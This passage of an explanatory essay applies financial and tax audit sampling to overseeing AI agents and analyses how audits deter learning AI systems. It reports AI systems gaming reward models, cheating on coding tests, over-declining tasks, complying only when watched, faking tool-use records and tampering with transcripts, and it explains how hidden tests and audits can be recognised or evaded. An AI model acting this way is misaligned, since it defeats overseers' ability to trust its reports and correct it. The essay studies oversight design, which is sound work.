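For each account, the auditor sets a *tolerable misstatement*, the total error that would be acceptable. *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, gives the example of a $1 million account with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. If the sample suggests errors of $10,000 in the whole account, the auditor can be reasonably sure that the true figure is below $50,000. If the estimate is close to $50,000, the risk that the true figure exceeds that limit may be too great.

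Auditors examine every item large enough that a single error in it could exceed the tolerable misstatement, and they sample the rest. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which covers American federal agencies, gives the example of checking all inventory items above $10 million and a sample of the others.

The auditor also has to sample from the right list. An auditor who checks only recorded sales will never find a sale that the client left out, so the PCAOB suggests starting from shipping documents and looking for the matching sales. Similarly, if one of the company's agents paid a refund without logging it, reviewers could read the whole log and miss the refund. To find it, they would have to start from the bank's list of payments.

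### Relying on the client's own checks

A client has *internal controls*, such as a rule that a second employee must approve each payment. If these work well, fewer errors reach the accounts and the auditor can test fewer transactions. The standard model is

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises, control risk is the chance that the client's controls fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it. Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and assumes that a material error will arise. If the client has no useful controls, detection risk can be at most 5%. If the controls stop half of these errors, detection risk can be as high as 10%, which reduces the necessary sample by almost a quarter.

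Auditors must test controls before relying on them. The PCAOB suggests that an auditor who wants to rely heavily on a control might accept a failure rate of 5% or less. GAO requires such a test to cover at least 45 transactions. If the auditor finds no failures in 45 transactions, they can be 90% confident that the failure rate is below 5%.

The client's controls may check every payment all year, and the auditor uses a sample to test whether those controls worked. Financial auditing is therefore a weaker precedent for abandoning continuous monitoring than it first appears. A company that audited 1% of its agents' tasks and had no other controls would rely on its sample much more than a financial auditor does.

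### Sampling dollars instead of transactions

In *monetary-unit sampling*, the auditor draws individual dollars at random and checks the transactions they belong to. Suppose the company's agents pay $15 million in refunds in a month, and the company will tolerate $300,000 in overpayments. If it expects to find no errors, it can choose a sample in three steps:

1. Divide $300,000 by 3 to get a sampling interval of $100,000. The 3 comes from the rule of three and gives 95% confidence.
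2. Pick a random dollar among the first $100,000 of refunds, and then every 100,000th dollar after it.
3. Review the whole refund to which each chosen dollar belongs.

The sample size is

n = 3 × 15,000,000 / 300,000 = 150

If $300,000 of the refunds were overpayments, 2% of the dollars would be wrong, and a random sample of 150 dollars would miss every overpayment about 5% of the time. This assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognised only 80% of errors, the company would need to review about 188 refunds for the same 5% risk, which would cost $752.

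A $1,000 refund is 20 times as likely to be in the sample as a $50 one, and any refund of $100,000 or more is certain to be. The method is therefore much better at catching a single large theft than an ordinary random sample is. With 150 reviews a month, the company has a 40% chance of catching an agent that sends $50,000 to the wrong account in one transfer. The random 1% audit, which takes 1,000 reviews a day, had a 0.8% chance. Splitting the theft into 1,000 refunds of $50 would only reduce the chance of catching it from 40% to about 33%.

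The method is less suited to finding recorded amounts that are too low. If an agent paid out a $5,000 refund but recorded it as $5, the refund would be a thousand times less likely to be selected. Here too, the company should sample from the bank's figures.

When auditors find an error, they estimate what it implies for the transactions they didn't check. GAO gives an example with a sampling interval of $300,000. A $100 error in a $1,000 item means 10% of the item is wrong, so the auditor counts it as 10% of the interval, or $30,000. A $50,000 error in a $500,000 item counts as only $50,000, because every item larger than the interval is in the sample.

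The auditor then adds an allowance for chance. If the company found one refund that was 10% too high, its best estimate of total overpayments would be $10,000, but the 95% upper limit would rise from $300,000 to about $317,500. With a sample of 150, even one small error would therefore put the upper limit above what the company will tolerate.

Auditors who expect some errors start with a larger sample. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling tutorial*, a guide to audit software, uses an account of about $46 million, with a tolerable misstatement of 3% and expected errors of 1%. In its example, the auditor should contact 219 customers. If the auditor expected no errors, about 100 would be enough, assuming 95% confidence, which fits the tutorial's figures.

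Auditors use the sample to draw a conclusion about the whole account. In an example from HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, the error has a 95% probability of not exceeding $28,702.70, just below the tolerable $29,000. Strictly speaking, the 95% is how often the method produces a limit at least as high as the actual error, not the probability that this particular account is sound.

### Inspecting the auditors

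Regulators also inspect audit firms. Under the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the board annually inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 companies that issue securities to the public. It inspects smaller firms at least once every three calendar years, with a few exceptions. Inspectors read the working papers for parts of selected audits and interview the people who did the work. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, inspectors choose most audits based on risk and the rest at random, to make the selection less predictable.

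More frequent inspection may make auditors more careful. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* links annual inspection of small and midsize firms to more rigorous audit decisions than inspection every three years. The PCAOB decides how often to inspect a firm based on its number of clients, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but the findings also held for firms that had moved from the three-year cycle to the annual one.

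Inspection results can be hard to interpret. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they checked at the four largest firms in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Inspectors checked 64 audits at each firm, so the drop in 2025 is very unlikely to be due to chance. PCAOB staff reported that audit quality had improved across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, 2026).

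CLS Blue Sky Blog doubts that the firms improved so quickly, because earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget. The blog suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, but says this is speculation because the process is confidential. The published rates can't show whether reported deficiencies fell because auditors made fewer mistakes or because inspections became less sensitive.

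The inspections are also about to change. In June 2026 the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans for inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' own quality control systems (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). On 2 November the SEC approved rule changes that he considers the foundation of this plan, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. Inspectors could then find the cause of repeated mistakes sooner, but with fewer files to read, they will have less evidence of whether a firm's controls work in practice.

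### Verifying only bad results

Another way to save on audits is to check only the reports that someone could gain by faking. Robert Townsend developed this idea in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). He considered a lender who has to pay to verify how well a borrower's project has turned out.

Suppose a borrower needs $100 for a project that will return either $200 or $60, with equal probability. Verifying the result costs the lender $10, and the lender must get back $100 on average after this cost. If repayments depended on the borrower's word alone, the borrower would always report $60.

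In Townsend's solution, the borrower owes a fixed $150. If the borrower pays it, the lender has no reason to verify the project's result, because the payment doesn't depend on it. If the borrower reports the bad result, the lender always verifies it and takes the $60. The lender receives $150 half the time and $50 after verification costs the other half, for an average of $100. This is much like an ordinary loan, with bankruptcy proceedings as the verification.

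Always verifying bad reports is more than the lender needs to do. After a good result, an honest borrower keeps $50 and a liar keeps nothing, so the threat could be much weaker and still work. Suppose the lender verifies bad reports with probability p and takes all $200 from a borrower who lied. A liar who escapes verification pays $60 and keeps $140, so honesty is at least as profitable when

200 − D ≥ 140 × (1 − p)

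where D is the repayment after a good result. The lender breaks even when D is 140 + 10p. Together these give a minimum p of about 62%.

| | Always verify bad reports | Verify 62% of bad reports |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment after a good result | $150 | $146.15 |
| What an honest borrower keeps after a good result | $50 | $53.85 |
| Average cost of verification per loan | $5 | $3.08 |

Random verification saves almost 40% of the cost and leaves the borrower better off. Townsend recognised that random verification could improve on his solution, and later economists worked out how. In *Samurai Accountant* (1987), Kim Border and Joel Sobel studied an authority that wants to collect money from people whose wealth it can't see. They found that it should audit at random, with a higher probability for people who claim to have less.

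In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989), Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png extended the theory to risk-averse people. They found that the authority should audit at random and reward people whose reports turn out to be true. Suppose the company pays $100 to customers who report a damaged parcel, and audits half of the claims. A dishonest customer who gets nothing if caught expects $50. If the company instead paid $90 for unaudited claims and $110 for claims confirmed by an audit, honest customers would still average $100, but dishonest ones would expect only $45. The company could then deter fraud equally well with fewer audits.

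All these schemes require commitment. Once borrowers report honestly, each verification costs the lender $10 and only confirms their reports. A lender who secretly skipped some checks would save money until borrowers found out, as in the inspection game.

### Income that someone else reports

Tax offices also worry most about reports that are too low, but employers and banks often tell them what they have paid each person. In Denmark, the tax office could compare these figures with people's tax returns without waiting for an audit. It relied far more on occasional audits for income that only the taxpayer reports, such as much of what the self-employed earn.

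Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured how much tax people evaded on each kind of income. They selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax office thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The audits allow an unusually direct comparison between a continuous data feed and occasional checks. In the 2010 working paper, also titled *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and 37% of the income that they reported themselves. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so overall evasion was only about 2%, and nearly nine-tenths of it came from the other 5% of income.

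The experiment randomised audits and letters but not who reported the income, so some of the gap could reflect differences between self-employed and salaried people. Auditors would also have missed evasion they couldn't recognise, so the true rate for self-reported income may be higher. Even so, the gap is so large that the data feed probably explains most of it. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary of the research, attributes low evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

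Audits still had an effect on income that no third party reported. Kleven and colleagues found that people reported substantially more of this income after an audit, apparently because it raised their estimate of the chance of being caught. The threatening letters also increased reporting, and did so more when they gave a higher audit probability. Neither audits nor letters had a significant effect on income that third parties already reported.

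According to its 2024 data book, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited about 0.4% of the individual tax returns filed for 2014 to 2022. If someone hides $1,000 of tax, and an audit would certainly make them repay it with the 75% penalty for civil fraud, the expected cost at that average rate is $7. By Becker's reasoning, almost everyone should cheat, but the IRS also automatically matches returns against reports from employers and banks, which it doesn't count as auditing. It also targets its audits, so a suspicious return faces a higher risk than the average.

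In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) studied over 53,000 random audits in the United Kingdom and found that people reported more tax for at least five years after an audit. This brought in about 1.5 times as much extra revenue as the audits uncovered. The effect faded over time, and faded faster for income that varies a lot from year to year. They think this is because an audit gives the tax office information about a person's income, which makes lying harder until the information goes out of date. In the United States, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) estimate in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that the later revenue is at least three times what the original audit raises.

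The company could get its own data feed from its bank. A simple program could compare every refund with the customer's original payment and flag any that was larger. This would cost almost nothing per refund, and reviewers could concentrate on violations that payment records don't reveal, such as a refund of the right amount to a customer who wasn't entitled to one.

### Roads in Indonesia

Making an audit certain doesn't necessarily stop cheating. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before building began, Olken arranged for randomly chosen villages to be told that the probability of an audit had risen to 100%.

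To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much material the builders had used. The researchers used these estimates, along with local prices and wages, to work out what each road should have cost, and compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. In villages facing the usual audit risk, nearly 28% of the spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced this share by about 8 percentage points.

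Raising the audit probability 25-fold therefore prevented less than a third of the losses. The auditors often found only procedural faults, such as missing paperwork, and these rarely led to serious punishment. In the deterrence formula, p was 1, but s and F were still low. Village officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so some corruption may have shifted to a form that the auditors were less likely to penalise.

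The company could make the same mistake if it spent $400,000 a day reviewing every task but only checked that agents had filled in the right forms, because it would mostly learn which agents were good at paperwork.

Olken's result still supports audits. An 8-point reduction is a substantial saving on a road, while inviting more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the spending had little effect on average. But even in villages that were certain to be audited, auditors visited at particular times and had to reconstruct what had happened since the work began, so these villages were not under continuous monitoring.

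### Continuous auditing

Accountants have long tried to bring something like the tax office's data feed into company audits. Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described an early version in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991). Their system at AT&T Bell Laboratories took data from the telephone company's billing software, checked it against rules set by auditors, and raised an alarm when something looked wrong. This kind of *continuous auditing* counts as continuous monitoring if it covers every transaction.

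Some of these rules are simple enough for a program to test on every transaction, so there is little reason to test them on a sample. For example, the refunds the company's agents order in a day should add up to the refunds that leave its bank account, and no purchase should receive the same refund twice.

Some audit tests compare a reported figure with an estimate. GAO describes an auditor who expects a client to pay $80 million in interest, based on average debts of $1 billion and a rate of 8%. The accounts show $95 million, and the auditor had decided to investigate any difference above $5 million. Managers have to show how much their borrowing and interest rates rose, not just that they rose. A rate of 9% accounts for $10 million of the difference, and an extra $50 million of average debt accounts for another $4.5 million. The auditor confirms both from the lenders' letters and statements,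 and accepts the remaining $0.5 million without an explanation.

A program could make this comparison every day, but someone would still have to get the explanation and check it. If the limit were too tight, the auditors would spend their time on harmless differences, like the reviewers whose scanner flags 5% of harmless tasks.

Continuous auditing has therefore replaced some routine sampling, particularly in companies' internal audit departments, but it has not replaced the auditor's judgement. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can test every transaction and still miss a material error, because the test was unsuitable or the auditor failed to recognise the problem. The PCAOB often finds that auditors have poorly checked when a client should count revenue and how much it expects to lose on bad loans. Loan losses depend on whether borrowers will repay in the future, which a feed of past payments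 cannot establish.

Continuous auditing has not led to continuous public reporting. Auditors still give their opinion on a listed company's accounts once a year. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting American companies publish one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones, as Bracewell's *The SEC's Mixed Message* (2026) explains. A company that collects data every second can still have good reasons, such as cost, to publish it less often.

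### What an autonomous system may lack

Financial auditors can rely on small samples partly because other people keep matching records. If a client invents a sale, the customer and the customer's bank will have no record of it. GAO advises that data from an independent outside source are generally more reliable than data from inside the organisation, and that internal data are more reliable if the accounting staff can't alter them.

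An autonomous system may write the only record of what it did. If an agent sends a refund, the company can check with the bank or ask the customer. But if an agent reads a customer's private file without needing to, no outsider will notice, and an auditor who sees only the agent's own account has nothing to check it against. The company should therefore record what its agents do on a separate system that they can't change, and choose its samples from that record.

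Legal penalties also support financial audits. Managers who falsify accounts can go to prison, and auditors who overlook the falsification can lose their licence. On 5 August 2026 the SEC announced a new unit to pursue misconduct by accountants and auditors, though Bracewell expects it to concentrate on repeated and serious violations. A company can similarly sue a contractor, but it can't fine an agent that it runs itself. Auditing such an agent can still reveal faults that the company needs to fix, but any deterrence would have to come from something other than legal liability.

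An auditor who returns to the same client learns where errors tend to occur. GAO notes that auditors can use this knowledge to choose samples more efficiently, and that combining several tests in one sample may not be efficient in the first two years, when auditors know less about the client's controls. However, an auditor who wants to keep a client may hesitate to criticise it.

A company's staff and procedures usually change slowly enough for last year's audit to be a useful guide. A software update can completely change an autonomous system overnight, and annual audits of AI developers face the same problem. After an update, the company can't assume that a control that worked last week still works. Because its reviewers miss one failure in five, it would need about 57 clean reviews, instead of 45, to be 90% confident that the control fails less than 5% of the time. These reviews would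 cost $228, so the company could afford to repeat the test after every update.

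## Whether audits deter AI systems that learn

An AI system can't pay a fine, so penalizing it can mean lowering its reward during training, removing permissions once it is in use, or fining the company that runs it.

### What a penalty is for a machine

Many AI systems learn partly by *reinforcement learning*. The system attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*, and the training software adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If an audit during training lowers the reward for a violation, violations become rarer even if the system is unaware of the audit. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentivized" to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the system reasons about rewards.

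If an audit shows that an agent has sent refunds to the wrong accounts, the company can stop it from paying any refund above $50. Taking away permissions in this way limits later damage, but it deters the first violation only if the agent anticipates being caught and adjusts its behavior. An agent that starts every task with no memory of the last one may not take its future permissions into account.

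*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) sets three conditions for using a permission or resource as an incentive. The agent must be able to observe it when deciding what to do. The company must grant or withdraw it according to verified results, not the agent's own claims. The permission or resource must also change what the agent can do or gain.

By these standards, persuasive wording in an agent's instructions is not an incentive. Su tested such wording with two language models and 60 tasks and found no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. The experiment did not measure rule-breaking, so a warning about audits might still reduce violations.

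Stating a rule can have a large effect. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), some AI models cheated on programming tasks by passing the tests without following the specification. When researchers added one sentence stating the rule, every model stopped cheating. The company should therefore make its rules explicit before it pays for audits to enforce them.

A fine on the company affects an agent only through how the company's managers respond. They might retrain the agent, restrict it or audit it more often. The economics of deterrence applies to these managers much as it does to contractors.

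### Why rare penalties are hard to learn from

A reward is only a number, so a system in training can't run out of money to pay a fine. Becker's cheapest policy, very rare audits with enormous penalties, therefore looks more practical here than for a contractor with a $500 deposit. But the training software learns from the fines the system actually receives, not from their average.

Suppose every audit recognises a violation, and a violation then costs F points of reward. If p × F is always 1, the average penalty is 1 point whatever the audit probability. The variance, which measures how widely the penalties spread around that average, is

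p × F² − 1 = (1 − p) / p

At an audit probability of 2%, the variance is 49. At 20%, it is only 4.

A contractor who hears that there is a 2% chance of a 50-point fine can work out the average without ever paying one. The training software, however, sees about 49 violations go unpunished for each one that costs 50 points. Suppose it adjusts the system after every 512 answers, and 51 of them are violations:

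| Audit probability | Fine | Variance of the penalty | Chance that none of the 51 is fined | Average fine per violation, with its typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 49 | 36% | 1 ± 0.98 |
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 7% | 1 ± 0.61 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | Under 0.01% | 1 ± 0.28 |

When 2% of answers are audited, the software often learns nothing about violations from a batch of answers. A fine can outweigh everything else in its batch, and the software may also discourage harmless features of the fined answer, such as its length. These errors tend to cancel out over many batches, but each one changes the system in the meantime. Larger batches or smaller adjustments would reduce the noise but require more computing.

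### An experiment with random and targeted audits

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on small language models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second AI system that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. A reward model is a kind of continuous monitor because it scores every answer, but it can have serious blind spots.

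Wang and colleagues used two reward models for this training, and neither could verify facts. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and language models trained with it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Of the two kinds of language model trained with it, one left 67% of simple factual questions unanswered and the other left 98%. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

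The researchers used two larger reward models as the audits' standard of true quality. An unaudited answer kept its ordinary score, while an audited answer received the more accurate score and a fine if the ordinary score had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. The fine was F times the excess, with p × F fixed at 1 in three of the conditions.

After training, AI judges from another family of models compared the final answers to 300 prompts with answers from before the reinforcement learning:

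| Audits during training | Share of answers audited | How often judges preferred the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66.6% |
| Random, F = 50 | 2% | 67.2% |
| Random, F = 20 | 5% | 70.9% |
| Random, F = 5 | 20% | 71.4% |
| Random, no fine | 5% | 68.0% |
| Targeted, F = 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% |
| Every answer, no fine | 100% | 75.7% |

With the average fine held constant, a tenfold rise in the audit probability increased the judges' preference for the final answers by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare audits with large fines were barely better than none. This differs from the behavior of Friesen's students, who knew the exact odds and mostly responded more to larger fines than to more likely audits. It is closer to how people behave when they have to learn a risk from experience.

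Nearly all of the improvement came when the audit rate rose from 2% to 5%. Raising it from 5% to 20% added only half a point, although the three training runs at 5% varied enough to make the exact pattern uncertain. The experiment therefore supports avoiding very rare audits more strongly than it supports using very frequent ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to variance. The training software rates each answer against others to the same prompt. The worst rating was −28.7 at a 2% audit rate, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits. When audits were rare, a few fined answers therefore dominated each adjustment.

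Frequent audits also give the software more accurate scores to learn from, which could improve the answers without any deterrence. To check this, the researchers ran 5% audits without fines. These gained 1.4 points over no audits, compared with 4.3 points with fines. The researchers didn't repeat the check at 20%, where the more accurate scores would presumably matter more.

The 2% audits halved the share of the language model's score increase that true quality didn't justify, from 41% to 20%, but the judges hardly noticed a difference. An overseer who measured success only by what the audits penalised would have thought this policy worked well.

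The targeted audits checked an answer whenever two ordinary reward models disagreed about it by more than a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to select 5% of answers, but disagreement grew as the language model changed, and the share rose to 8.2%, about two-thirds more than planned. Random audits stayed at their planned rate.

At a 5% audit rate, random audits improved the judges' verdict by 0.28 points per thousand audits, and targeted audits improved it by 0.26. This supports the researchers' conclusion that random audits are as efficient as targeted ones, but only at that rate. Random audits improved the verdict by 0.10 points per thousand at a 2% rate and by 0.08 at 20%. The audit rate affected efficiency more than whether the researchers chose answers at random.

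A system that learns may learn where an audit threshold lies. Wang and colleagues tested for this with a method economists use to detect taxpayers who report income just below the point where a higher rate begins. Under targeted audits, 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold. Under random audits, which have no threshold, the excess was 0.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, includes zero, so this is weak evidence of evasion. The audit rate also rose, so the system didn't escape the audits on a large scale.

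Checking every answer still gave the best result. Randomly auditing 5% of answers, with fines, gave a little under half as much improvement over no audits, and targeted audits gave about 70% as much. Two common measures that apply to every answer did worse than no audits. A penalty for long answers lowered the judges' preference to 60.4%, and using the lower of two reward models' scores lowered it to 61.4%.

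The language models in the experiment had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the researchers tested audits on just one pairing of language model and reward model. The violations were answers that received more reward than they deserved, not deliberate theft. The results are a good reason for developers to avoid very rare, severe penalties in training, but they provide little evidence about whether audits would deter a more capable system from a planned violation.

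### When the auditor learns too

Wang and colleagues fixed the probability of their random audits, so nothing the system did could lower it. Agarwal and colleagues study two AI systems that both learn, each with its own rewards. A *solver* answers questions, and an *auditor* decides whether to check the answers.

Let g be the extra reward the solver gets from a persuasive wrong answer, and F the difference between its reward for a good verdict and a bad one. The auditor earns b for catching a wrong answer, pays c for each audit, and pays a further h if the answer turns out to be right. If audits always reveal the truth, there is only one balance point. The auditor checks with probability g / F, as in the inspection game, and the share of wrong answers is

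f = (c + h) / (b + h)

A larger penalty for the solver again changes only how often audits happen. With b at 100, c at 4 and h at zero, 4% of answers are wrong. Raising h to 20 to discourage unnecessary audits increases that share to 20%.

Training may never settle at this point. Suppose h is zero, g is 1 and F is 20, so the balance is 5% audits and 4% wrong answers. The two systems can then go round in a cycle:

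1. More than 4% of answers are wrong. Audits earn more than they cost, and training makes the auditor check more often.
2. Audits rise above 5%. Wrong answers now lose the solver reward on average, and they become rarer.
3. Wrong answers fall below 4%. Audits no longer pay for themselves, and the auditor learns to check less.
4. Audits fall below 5%. Wrong answers become profitable again, and the cycle restarts.

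Agarwal and colleagues respond by changing the rewards during training. In their experiment, a solver based on a 7-billion-parameter language model either wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor read the program and could write a test meant to expose a bug. A separate controller chose among eight sets of rewards.

The controller scored each set of rewards by its results: 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for a declined task, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an uncaught error. It favoured sets that had recently scored well, while still trying those whose value was uncertain. It kept each set in place for a while so that the solver and the auditor could adapt.

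Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks for which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards, or with the solver trained alone, the share stayed at about 60%. On 400 tasks from a separate programming benchmark, the adaptively trained solver submitted wrong programs for 56.75% of tasks, while a solver trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward did so for 84%.

Part of this improvement came from the solver declining more tasks. On the separate benchmark, the adaptively trained solver was the most reliable when it answered, but it solved fewer tasks overall than the solver with the simple reward. Measured by the controller's own values, it did worse than the original model had before this training. In another variant, a solver that was trained alone and rewarded for declining learned to decline almost everything.

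The experiment also doesn't show that a small number of checks is enough. The auditor read every program the solver submitted, so it was a continuous monitor, and each method had only one training run. The company could prevent the cycle more simply by committing to a minimum audit rate, slightly above 5% in the example, that a learning auditor can't reduce.

### Reviewing episodes the system cannot pick out

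Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that people closely review a random fraction of a system's *episodes* (complete attempts at a task) and train the system on those. The system must be unable to tell these episodes from the rest while it acts, so that it can earn a high reward only by behaving well in general.

With $4,000 a day, the company could have people review 1,000 episodes at $4 each or 100 at $40 each. The more expensive reviews might be better if the extra care raises sensitivity, because an undetected violation can earn a full reward, which teaches the system to repeat it.

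Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that rewards can fail to produce the right behaviour even when the overseer is smarter than the system, because the overseer may judge an action less accurately than the system does. For example, an agent might answer a customer with a paragraph copied from another customer's private file. Even a careful reviewer may think the answer is excellent if they don't know where the paragraph came from.

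The proposal also depends on hiding which episodes people will review. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) measures the *oversight flip*, the share of monitored episodes in which a system complies minus the share of unmonitored ones. The researchers rewarded language models for following a company policy that sometimes worked against users. They expected an ordinary model to follow the policy everywhere. But a model with a strong goal of helping users could earn the same reward by complying only when someone was watching, and the researchers warn that reinforcement learning can amplify this difference. If a system complied in 95% of monitored episodes and 40% of the others, and could recognise an audit, auditors would measure 95% compliance.

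*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses what hidden tests can achieve when a system may have goals of its own. In the model, an overseer can't punish the system but can decide whether to use it. A system that can recognise the tests will pass them all and then pursue any goals of its own, so the overseer makes tests look identical to real work and erases the system's memory after each one.

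Suppose a system with bad intentions gains R from a violation in real use and loses 1 if it is put to use and behaves well. It gets nothing if the overseer rejects it. The overseer accepts only systems that pass all N tests. Since the system can't tell where it is, it has the same chance x of behaving well each time, and its average payoff is

x^N × ((1 − x) × R − x)

This is highest when

x = N / (N + 1) × R / (R + 1)

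If R is 9, the system does best with these probabilities:

| Number of tests | Chance of behaving well each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 60% | 36% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 20 | 86% | 5% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% |

A badly intentioned system would never pass hidden tests if it behaved badly in every task, but it would gain nothing from passing if it always behaved well. Hidden tests therefore expose most such systems and improve the behaviour of those that pass.

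An overseer could use the tests mainly to reject bad systems or mainly to improve their behaviour. In the example, no overseer can get a badly intentioned system to behave well more than 90% of the time, because the system would then prefer to be rejected. That limit may be acceptable if a violation does as much harm as a good action does good, since the overseer gains from any system that behaves well more than half the time. If a violation does 100 times as much harm, the overseer gains only if the system behaves well more than about 99% of the time. That is above the 90% limit, so the overseer should only try to reject the system.

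Chen and colleagues find that with enough hidden tests, an overseer can reject bad systems almost perfectly, even if it can't commit to a policy in advance. Getting the best possible behaviour from a bad system does require that commitment. An overseer that can't erase the system's memory can instead randomise the number of tests, but this fails completely without commitment, because the overseer must sometimes deploy a system without knowing whether it is safe.

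A company can easily erase the memory of a program that it can copy and restart. This is harder with the long-lived personal agents that Su describes, which keep a mailbox, an account and a record of their earlier work. Such an agent might later find traces of a test, or notice that a supposed customer has no history.

### Agents that hide what they did

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026), by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, adds concealment to the theory. In their model, an agent can break a rule and then spend effort making the violation harder to detect. More frequent audits deter some violations but give agents that still break the rule more reason to hide it, according to Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*.

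Suppose an agent stands to lose permissions worth 100 points to it. Like the contractor that forged its records, it can spend 3 points to cut sensitivity from 80% to 20%:

| Audit probability | Average cost of an open violation | Average cost of a hidden one | What a violator does | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 3.2 | Leaves the evidence | 0.8% |
| 10% | 8 | 5 | Hides it | 2% |

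With ten times as many audits, an agent now breaks the rule only if it gains more than 5 points by doing so, instead of 0.8. But the detection probability rises only two and a half times, because reviewers now recognise 20% of the violations they examine instead of 80%. If the company assumed that sensitivity was still 80%, it would underestimate the remaining violations by a factor of four.

Rare random audits can still deter every agent in the model as long as the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent does not learn before it acts which tasks the overseer will audit, and the overseer can build a strong enough penalty into the agent's goals.

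The need to protect evidence became clear in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, investigators found that at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of software tool use. Some agents tried to alter local logs that the investigators did not rely on.

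*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* describes an experiment in which every action was recorded out of the agents' reach, and concludes that an agent's own report is a weak safeguard. *Truthgate* (2026) also checks coding agents against a record they can't edit.

The selection may not stay secret if an AI system makes it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked four models to choose customer requests at random for human review. They warn that such a system can select the intended share of requests and still be predictable, because its choice may depend on something in the request that others can see or control. For example, if it picked every request whose number ended in 00, it would select 1% of them, but anyone who could influence the numbering could avoid review. The company should select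 requests with a proper random number generator and use AI systems only to review them.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. The company can set rewards in training, but it can't be sure that the trained system will later care about those rewards or about losing permissions. Fear of an audit can also backfire. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the Hugging Face incident, points out that agents have a reason to attack an audit that they believe in and can reach.

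The same paper discusses *honeytokens*, false records planted as bait that alert the overseer when someone uses them. Joshua Gans argued that their possible existence "will make AI agents more cautious if they fear getting caught". Suppose the company adds 100 fake customer accounts to 9,900 real ones. An agent that opens 20 accounts at random without permission has about an 18% chance of opening at least one fake. Honeytokens cost the company almost nothing per task, unlike audits, but they work only while the agent can't tell which accounts are fake.

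Gans and Holden also suggest rewarding agents for stopping. Suppose a task is impossible within the rules, and the agent gets 10 points for apparently completing it and nothing otherwise. If an agent caught cheating only loses those points, cheating always has a better average score than stopping. If the agent instead gets 6 points for reporting that it can't finish, cheating has a better average score only when the chance of being caught is below 40%. The overseer has to verify these reports too, or it could end up with an agent that declines almost everything, like one of Agarwal and colleagues' solvers.

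### Can a system tell when someone is checking?

The main objection to auditing and testing AI systems is that a capable system may recognise the audit or test. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their models sometimes said during safety tests that they were being tested, and both found signs that the models behaved better when they believed this. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it, so counting these statements doesn't measure how often models recognise tests.

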